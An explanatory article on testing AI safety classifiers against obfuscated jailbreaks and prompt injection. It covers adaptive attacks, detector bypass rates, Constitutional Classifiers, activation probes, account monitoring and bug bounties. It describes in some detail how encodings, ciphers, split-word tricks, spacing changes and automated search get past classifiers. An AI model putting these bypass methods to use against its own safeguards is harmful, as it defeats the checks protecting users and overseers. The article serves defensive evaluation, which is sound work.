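A static test measures average performance over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works, as in the earlier example with five obfuscations. If a system has perfect decoders for nine of ten equally common obfuscations and its classifier misses the tenth, it blocks 90% of the test messages. An attacker who uses the tenth still gets through every time.

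An average can also mislead when no single obfuscation always works. Suppose Base64 gets through for half of the forbidden requests and a Caesar cipher for the other half. Each has an attack success rate of 50%, but a person who tries both gets every answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend taking the best attack for each input before averaging. If *s(t, x)* is 1 when obfuscation *t* works for request *x* and 0 when it doesn't, the figure to report is

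mean over *x* of [max over *t* of *s(t, x)*]

In the example this is 100%. Taking the average for each obfuscation first, and then the larger of the two, gives only 50%.

Adding more random tests doesn't help much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who studies the system and looks for one may find it quickly.

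### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers developed methods for testing against adaptive attackers mostly on images. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but that a classifier mislabels. Attackers usually make one using the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error. They shift every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

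Some defences cleaned up the image before classification, much as a normaliser cleans up text. Athalye and colleagues examined a set that cropped and rescaled the image, compressed it, reduced its number of brightness levels or rebuilt it from patches of other images. The developers had reported that the best versions still labelled over 60% of images correctly under attack.

These defences looked strong because reducing the brightness levels is a form of rounding. If the cleaning step rounds 0.637 to 0.6, it also rounds 0.638 to 0.6, so a small change to the pixel makes no difference to the result. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues got around this by treating the cleaned image as nearly the same as the original. They ran the real cleaning step to get the classifier's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing.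 The resulting directions were slightly wrong but good enough over many rounds. For steps that made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of those choices. With these methods, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They couldn't weaken the claims made for the other two, both of which trained the classifier on adversarial examples. An adaptive test can therefore support a defence as well as refute it.

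Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded ten methods of detecting altered images, two of which normalised the input. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to evade the detector as well, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration.

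In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advise developers to try as hard as they can to show that their finished defence doesn't work. Running old attacks with the default settings isn't enough. They also recommend checking the attack itself. It should succeed more often when it is allowed to alter the image more, and always succeed when there is no limit. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and the defence may only look strong. A similar check for text is to try each obfuscation on the target model without any classifier. If the model can't recover the request, blocking it doesn't show that the classifier adds protection.

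Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to treat their checklist as proof, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues later made the same objection, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), to researchers who used five warning signs of useless gradients as a conclusive test.

By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting the attack to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and, wherever possible, targeted the whole defence, including any preprocessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of the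 "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) also found that a more recent image defence was only very slightly robust.

These counts don't give the failure rate of defences in general, because the researchers chose which ones to study. Text also differs from images. Someone who attacks an image classifier normally has to keep the picture looking the same, while someone who obfuscates a request can rewrite all of it, as long as the target model can still recover the meaning. But text can't be changed by tiny amounts, the way a pixel value can go from 0.637 to 0.638, so gradients are a less reliable guide for the attacker. With text, as with images, testers should design the attack around the finished defence.

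### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied this approach to twelve published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that an assistant reads for a user. The defences included special instructions to the target model, extra training, separate detectors and checks that depend on a secret.

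Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods, adapted from images, which they found unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model trains on the scores of its own attempts.
- Search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts.
- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

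Each family of attacks repeats the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and updating the approach. Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. One model given extra training to resist prompt injection blocked all but 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the search attack succeeded against it 96% of the time.

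Of these defences, the four detectors are the most similar to safety classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested them in a simulated office, where an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled messages, travel and documents. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the hidden instruction.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
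|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

(The median leaves out cases in which the search never succeeded, and the Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that its detector made impossible.)

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed 71% of the time against a search designed to get past it. It was the most resistant of the four detectors, but it also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. When the assistant ran on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so that test couldn't show whether a detector helped. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% with one.

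These percentages don't predict how often a safety classifier would fail. A prompt injection detector has to judge whether the assistant should obey an instruction that may be harmless in itself, such as one to send an email. A safety classifier judges the subject of a request, which may be easier. The search also used each detector's confidence score, which a public chatbot doesn't have to reveal.

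The search included Base64, several other encodings and a number of languages, but many of the texts that got through were ordinary sentences resembling routine office instructions, which a normaliser would have left unchanged. Complete pipelines of safety classifiers can also fail. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0% on a set of catastrophic requests, but an attack designed for such pipelines succeeded on 71% of the same requests.

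Nasr and colleagues compared people with automated search on 29 combinations of task, defence and target model. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, but this comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked independently and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a capable individual.

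The competition also shows why the share of successful attempts is a poor measure when people choose what to send. For five of six target models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it (23.8% versus 9.3% for one model). PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. More likely, different people entered the two challenges, or some had practised on one before trying the other. Measuring whether anyone succeeded and how long it took is more informative.

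### Preparing the test

An operator should begin with a claim that testers could prove wrong, such as "Four experienced testers who know our normalisation steps will each spend 40 hours on 50 listed requests. They will get useful answers to no more than two, while the system blocks at most 0.1% of our customers' harmless messages." Unlike "Our classifier resists obfuscation", this specifies the attackers' knowledge and effort, what counts as success and how many harmless messages the system may block. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, proposes five principles that developers can follow as a step-by-step plan, and comes with a template of concrete questions.

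The operator should then give the testers the list of normalisation steps and the order in which they run. Such information helped Nasr and colleagues attack one defence, which runs the assistant twice and compares the results. Their search defeated it 76% of the time without a description of how it worked and 95% of the time with a full one. They recommend giving human testers this information as well, although participants in their own competition didn't know which defences were in place. Companies can share such details in confidence. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute's testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

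Developers also need to test the system on attacks they didn't use to build it. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence only on the attacks used to train it is likely to exaggerate its strength, as it may have in DecipherGuard's static test. Developers should withhold whole families of attacks from training, such as all substitution ciphers or all private codes explained in the message, because splitting the prompts at random would put Base64 messages, for example, in both the training and test sets. They should also use different requests in training and testing.

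With six families of obfuscation, a developer can train the classifier six times, each time leaving out a different family and testing on it. The lowest of the six results is the most useful. If the classifier blocks 95% of attacks from each of five withheld families but only 20% from the sixth, the average is 82.5%, but an attacker who finds the sixth will use it. This is still a static test, because nobody designs the withheld attacks around the defence, but it gives an early estimate of how the classifier will perform when attackers switch to an obfuscation for which the operator has no decoder.

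New examples of a familiar attack are easier to produce but test less. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, rewrote published jailbreaks before using them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. Rewriting can show whether a classifier has learned more than the original wording, but not how it handles a different kind of disguise.

Finally, testers need to fix the false alarm rate in advance. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a message. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so an attack success rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the two rates against each other across all thresholds, which is called an ROC curve. When Carlini and Wagner tested one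 of the image detectors on colour photographs, it had to flag 40% of the unaltered ones to catch 70% of attacks.

The harmless messages should include the kinds that a normaliser is likely to corrupt or an overly strict classifier to block, such as program code, puzzles, recipes with fractions and text in the other languages customers use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that a developer can make a system resist jailbreaks by training it to reject anything that looks like one, including harmless requests.

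Confirming a low false alarm rate takes a lot of messages. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 harmless messages would still contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. An operator that wants 95% confidence in a rate below 0.1% therefore needs to test at least 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. The same calculation doesn't work for attacks. After 3,000 failed attempts, the next person may try something unlike any of them, so the failures don't limit that person's chance of success.

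### Attacking the whole system

Testers should attack the whole system as users will receive it, including the normaliser, the input and output classifiers, the target model and any connected tools. Testing the input classifier alone can give results that are too pessimistic, because the target model may refuse a message that the classifier misses, or the output classifier may catch the reply. The results can also be too optimistic. If the normaliser cleans the text for the classifier but the target model receives the original, only a test of the whole system will show what the target model does with that original text.

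A test should measure whether the attacker gets a useful answer. When Anthropic tested its newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight target questions and compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. This method accounts for the capability loss that many ciphers cause, because a garbled answer scores low.

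Testers also need to check automatic grades. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a habit of language models and was not evidence about the defence. The researchers checked every reported success by hand. Graders can also miss real successes, particularly in coded replies, so testers should decode those before grading.

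Operators should test each request in both disguised and plain form and compare the results. An early version of the MLCommons benchmark did this by subtracting the share of acceptable replies under attack from the share without an attack. If 95% of replies to plain requests are acceptable and 70% of replies to disguised ones are, the difference is 25 percentage points. A small difference doesn't always mean that a system resists attacks, since the share of acceptable replies can't fall if the system already answers every harmful request in plain form.

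Tests should include conversations of several messages, because a user can explain a code in one message and use it in the next. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends testing decoding and paraphrasing layers with adaptive attacks of this kind instead of single fixed prompts.

### How much of the work can AI do?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because a person has to understand each defence and tailor the attack to it. Language models can now do part of that work. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked, which it used to propose and refine attacks. *AVISE* (2026) describes an automated test in which target models passed most cases when the prompts were fixed, but were vulnerable when a second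 language model adapted the prompts during the conversation. The sample was small, but the result fits the larger study by Nasr and colleagues.

An AI tester is especially useful for repetitive work, such as trying every combination of the operator's normalisation steps, writing thousands of variants and rerunning the tests overnight after each software update. But it tends to start from known ideas. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in their search that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet, and they regard surviving an automated attack as necessary but not sufficient evidence of robustness.

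Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much human judgement adds to the search for jailbreaks. They assembled 67 jailbreak components, including 17 ways to transform text or turn it into other media. The 67 components can form over 100 million combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen with guidance from experts. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

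| Model tested in July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts had mostly focused on the building blocks that worked best. Random and guided attacks tended to succeed in the same subjects, so a low-effort random search gave a good indication of where the weak points were, though it greatly understated how weak they were.

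The zeros should be read with caution because Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that change in response to the model's replies. Their test is very large but mostly static. Failing it is strong evidence of a weakness, while passing it shows that a system resists common jailbreaks and their combinations, which Timm and colleagues say doesn't guarantee security. An operator could sensibly run the cheap automated tests first, fix the weaknesses they reveal and then pay people to look for the rest.

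### Retesting after a repair

Attackers will adapt to each repaired version of a classifier. Suppose testers get "khoor" past the toy classifier, and the developer adds a decoder that shifts every letter back by three. Sending "khoor" again will show that the decoder works, but a tester who knows about the change will try a different shift, such as "uryyb". If the developer then adds a solver for all 25 shifts, the next tester will try something other than a Caesar cipher. Athalye and colleagues therefore count an attack as adaptive only if it takes account of the latest version of the defence. They compare the final adaptive attack to test data that researchers set aside until they have finished training a model.

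Withheld families lose their value in the same way. Once a developer has used the results on substitution ciphers to improve the classifier, those ciphers no longer test how it handles unfamiliar input. The operator needs to keep at least one family in reserve for the final test, or ask outsiders to devise new ones.

The retest should also cover attacks that failed before and harmless messages that used to pass. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's Grok. Their expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer version had at least as many as before in the other four subjects. Testing only biology would have overstated the progress.

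### Must the test assume unlimited effort?

An operator might object that Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plentiful computing power. No real attacker has unlimited time, and a defence that takes a month to defeat is better than one that takes a minute. Brückner and Scheffer raised a similar objection to assuming the worst possible opponent in spam filtering.

The objection is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't show that the defences in this study work. The search made at most 800 attempts per task and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Across all combinations of defence and target model, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, which a patient person could type by hand.

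Athalye and colleagues reject limits on computing power for another reason. They say an image classifier that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is true if the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can practise in private. On a live service, each failed attempt may cost money or get an account banned, and it gives the operator a chance to notice, so needing ten times as many attempts can matter a great deal.

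Effort is also the more informative measure when every system eventually fails. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tried to test. Breaking one model took about ten minutes and breaking another, released six months later, took over seven hours, a difference that a pass or fail result would have hidden. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also reports that, over the Institute's first two years of testing, safeguards are improving but every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass.

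Davies calls time to first success a "pretty rough metric", and his figures show why. The ten-minute attack was public and his team already knew it, so the time didn't include the work of inventing it. For one model, requests about biological misuse took around five hours to unlock and other harmful requests took around ten minutes, so a single figure for the whole model would have been misleading. Times also depend on who does the testing, and participants in Anthropic's tests reported their own times.

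A curve of success against effort gives more information than a single number. Suppose five testers work for up to 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 3, 8 and 20 hours, and two don't succeed in the time allowed. The operator can report that one in five had succeeded after 3 hours, two in five after 8 and three in five after 20. The median time to success is 20 hours, but the average is unknown because the other two testers ran out of time. If testers are still succeeding near the end, the test was too short to show where the curve levels off.

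For automated attacks, the operator can instead report the expected cost of a first success. If each attempt costs $4 and one in 50 succeeds, that is $200. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models where the search found no jailbreak, they could give only a lower limit on the cost.

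The time or cost of a first successful attack is a good measure when each attacker has to repeat the work, when the operator can see attempts, or when an answer is worth only a modest amount to the person who wants it. It is a poor measure when one person can post a working prompt for everyone else, or when a single dangerous answer could do irreversible harm. In those cases the operator should assume that somebody will make the effort, and should also measure how long an ordinary user needs to reuse the attack once it is public.

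## What have developers done beyond adding decoders?

No fixed list of decoders can be complete for a general chatbot, so an operator also needs defences that work on disguises that nobody has written a decoder for. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful case because the company has published two generations of them and described many of the attacks in between. Developers have also retrained classifiers after new attacks, watched accounts for suspicious patterns and limited who may use their strongest models.

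### Training on disguised text

The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model that was not trained to refuse write requests and replies for every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreaking techniques to them, sometimes combining several changes.

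Each disguised example keeps the label of the plain text it came from, so nobody has to decode it. The researchers altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which makes the classifier less likely to block everything encoded, the shortcut that Llama Guard may have learned in DecipherGuard. Training on more kinds of alteration generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate.

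In the automated test described earlier, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single disguise got answers to all ten of the test's questions.

An estimated 183 active human testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so an operator can learn little from this result about a classifier that customers would tolerate. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but those testers did not attack it.

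### Attacks on the first version

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a chatbot protected by the classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight target questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included using ciphers and encodings to get replies past the output classifier and replacing harmful words with innocent ones.

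The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They got automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, training on disguised text clearly had not solved the problem of encoded replies.

Anthropic gave government testers more help, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received details of the design, the classifiers' scores, and versions of Anthropic's models without safeguards. They got past the classifiers by using ciphers, substituting characters, and breaking a request into pieces that looked harmless inside a longer text.

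As an example of the last method, someone could ask the target model to join the first letters of "ham, eggs, lemons, limes, onions" and reply to the result. The letters spell "hello", but every item is an ordinary word, so a decoder has nothing to reverse. The classifier can find the hidden word only by following the instruction.

In one universal jailbreak, the government testers encoded whole exchanges in a way the classifiers missed. Anthropic reported restructuring its safeguards to address that whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. It also claimed that its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". That claim is too strong, since outside experts later found universal jailbreaks of a rebuilt version.

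### Judging the request and reply together

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described how Anthropic had rebuilt the system. They traced part of the earlier version's weakness to its use of separate input and output classifiers. Suppose a user makes "tea" stand for "hello" and spreads the explanation over a long message. The input classifier may miss the substitution, and an output classifier that receives only "tea" has no basis for blocking it.

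The exchange classifier first labels the request alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens together with the request, so it can compare "tea" with the instructions that gave the word its meaning. If the request was too scattered for the classifier to recognise at first, the target model may still put the pieces together in its reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled pieces often resembled ciphers that their classifier had already learned to block.

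Anthropic's classifier reads the prompt and the response together, which reduces the need for decoders because neither has to be readable alone. But the classifier still has to connect the two, and it is less capable than the model it protects, because Anthropic built it from Claude Haiku 3.5 to protect the larger Claude Opus 4.

The exchange classifier needed no special training, since the existing input classifier worked well in the new role. It took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now processed every reply.

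### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second classifier

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one checks every exchange and passes about 10% to the larger one. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange, so if it uses 1 unit, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the larger classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, the complete system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

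The arrangement also makes it easier to handle text that the first classifier can't read. A single classifier must either block all such text, including many harmless messages, or let it all through, including any attacks. A first-stage classifier can pass the text on for a closer check. Broken-Token's measure of characters per token would suit this first stage. A programmer who pasted in Base64 would then trigger a second check rather than an automatic refusal.

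However, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collection. This tests a fixed set of attacks, and a new obfuscation could look ordinary enough to get past the first stage.

### Probes inside the target model

The final system replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As a target model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

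probability = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The probe relies on the target model to interpret a message. If the model works out that "khoor" means "hello", some of its activations may resemble those that "hello" produces, and the probe can respond to them without a Caesar decoder. The proof by Ball and colleagues about fast filters doesn't rule out this kind of internal monitor. The approach should become more useful as target models learn to undo more ciphers. It depends on the model representing decoded content much as it represents plain content, which Cunningham and colleagues didn't test separately for ciphers.

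The researchers needed the probe to give an estimate at every token, but they had only one label for each whole exchange to train it on. Suppose two replies both begin "The usual greeting is", and only one continues with the forbidden "hello". Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% on the shared opening, although the opening is harmless in both.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't stop a reply. They also weighted each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is its averaged score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore penalised very little for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere. Without these two changes, more attacks got through.

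A probe also takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe for a target model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe was almost as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier and bases its decision on a weighted average of their scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation is about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

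Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final reply. This is plausible if the attacker can't observe the activations, but adaptive attacks remained a problem for the probes that Kramár and colleagues built. The probe by itself also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

Anthropic reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original. The 87% is measured against the 2025 rate of 0.38%, which came from a different version and only 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a newer implementation of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-stage system 0.036%. On those figures, the final system refuses about a third less than the old design but slightly more than the two versions in between,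 and its clearest advantage is that it needs less compute.

### How strong is the evidence of improvement?

Anthropic paid people to attack all four versions. Cunningham and colleagues counted the high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval for the rate |
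|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system's rate is 73% lower than the first system's, but it is based on only one discovery. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur independently at a constant rate. The upper limit for the final system is 5.57 expected discoveries in 198,000 queries. At that level, testers would make one or none only 2.5% of the time, because e^−5.57 × (1 + 5.57) is about 0.025. The lower limit is 0.025 expected discoveries, at which they would make at least one about 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by 0.198 million gives the interval in the last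 row.

All four intervals overlap, so the counts can't show which of the three newer systems is the most secure. Even the difference between the first system and the last could easily be chance. At the first system's rate, testers would expect 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 queries, but they would make one or none about 12% of the time.

Combining the newer systems, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, gives somewhat better evidence. If all four systems had the same true rate, 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities would be in the first system only about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that exchange classifiers are an improvement.

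Real attacks don't fit the Poisson assumptions very well, because one person may send thousands of similar messages and a single idea can lead to several discoveries. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with scoring guides, and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which somewhat strengthens the case for improvement. But the systems also protected different target models, so the comparison isn't exact.

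Four attacks on the first system worked on all eight questions, and their discoverers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One attack on the single exchange classifier worked on all eight, after 100 hours. Paid participants found no such attack on the two-stage system or the final one. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the failure of several hundred paid testers is weak evidence about what a few specialists could do.

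In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers and of OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using only feedback on whether the system blocked each message.

Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the results before publication, and both developed specific countermeasures. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. UK AISI still doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many messages.

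### Monitoring accounts and traffic

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has no record of the user's earlier attempts. Suppose a user sends "hello" and then "aGVsbG8=", and the toy system blocks both. A minute later the user sends "khoor", which passes. Alone, the last message looks like noise, but the three together suggest that the user is testing the classifier. A person or program reviewing the account could investigate without knowing how to decode "khoor".

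Such a review can also find successful attacks that would otherwise be missing from the operator's records. The reviewer can start with accounts that have triggered many blocks and check which of their later messages were not blocked.

Monitoring works best against attacks that need many attempts. UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries, on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. If a system had flagged half of those queries and the operator had closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. They could buy or steal some, but opening that many would be expensive and might attract attention. An attacker who practises elsewhere, or who copies a finished prompt, leaves a much shorter record.

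Anthropic also has its models review their own conversations. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in use since June 2026, in which Claude writes a short assessment immediately after replying and sends it to Anthropic's safety staff, not the user. Like a probe, this uses what the target model has already worked out about the message's meaning.

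On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't measure how many disguised attacks the system catches, because an attack that the expensive classifier also missed wouldn't count as a failure.

The reported false-positive rate was 1%, which is far too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, and the system flagged 78 of them and 1% of the rest, reviewers would receive about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be harmful. This helps explain why the system only passes conversations to further investigation and leaves blocking to other safeguards.

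Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. According to BusinessToday, Anthropic says the assessments don't collect additional data, but it may keep flagged conversations for investigation. The investigation happens after the model replies, so it can't stop the user from receiving that reply, though it can lead to a ban or a better classifier.

### Repairing a classifier after a report

In 2024 outside researchers reported that unusual spacing could get attacks past Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection. A word written as "h e l l o" breaks into many short tokens instead of the usual one, as encoded text does. Meta changed how version 2 divides text into tokens to make it less sensitive to such changes.

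This works much like a normalisation step inside the classifier. The target model still receives the original text, with the user's formatting intact. But it only helps against disguises that change how the text divides into tokens, not against the ordinary sentences that often worked in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues.

A more general approach is to retrain the classifier whenever someone discovers a new attack. Sharma and colleagues recommend adding this to their own system and cite *Rapid Response* by Peng and colleagues (2024), which proposes adapting a defence from only a few examples of each jailbreak. A developer can take one successful prompt, generate many variations and train the classifier on them. Unlike a decoder, retraining can also be used against role-play stories and indirect wording.

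Retraining limits how long an attack remains useful. If someone posts a working prompt and 200 people use it each day, a repair that takes 30 days allows 6,000 uses, while one that takes two days allows 400. Even with a quick repair, the first person to find the prompt still gets an answer. Each round of retraining can also add false alarms, and it requires the full retest described earlier.

The developer must first hear about the attack, and one purpose of bug bounty programmes is to encourage people to report such attacks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks of systems already in use and tests whether the company's monitoring can detect them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* also invited reports of biological jailbreaks found on social media and forums.

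Rewards cost little compared with training a large model. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme for Constitutional Classifiers and $55,000 after the public demonstration. But the programmes only attract people willing to report what they find. Someone who intends to use a working attack, or values it at more than the reward, has a reason to keep it secret.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

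Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The controls also covered Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

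The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The incident doesn't seem to have involved obfuscation. Anthropic mentions no cipher, encoding or disguised text, though it describes the technique too briefly to rule them out. Willison (2026) quotes the company as calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic treats the case as a dispute over where to set the limit, since defenders also routinely look for vulnerabilities. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion,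 but nothing in its description suggests that another decoder would have prevented the incident.

Anthropic made the repair in little more than two weeks by training a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on ordinary programming and debugging. The 99% figure does not cover adapted versions of the technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

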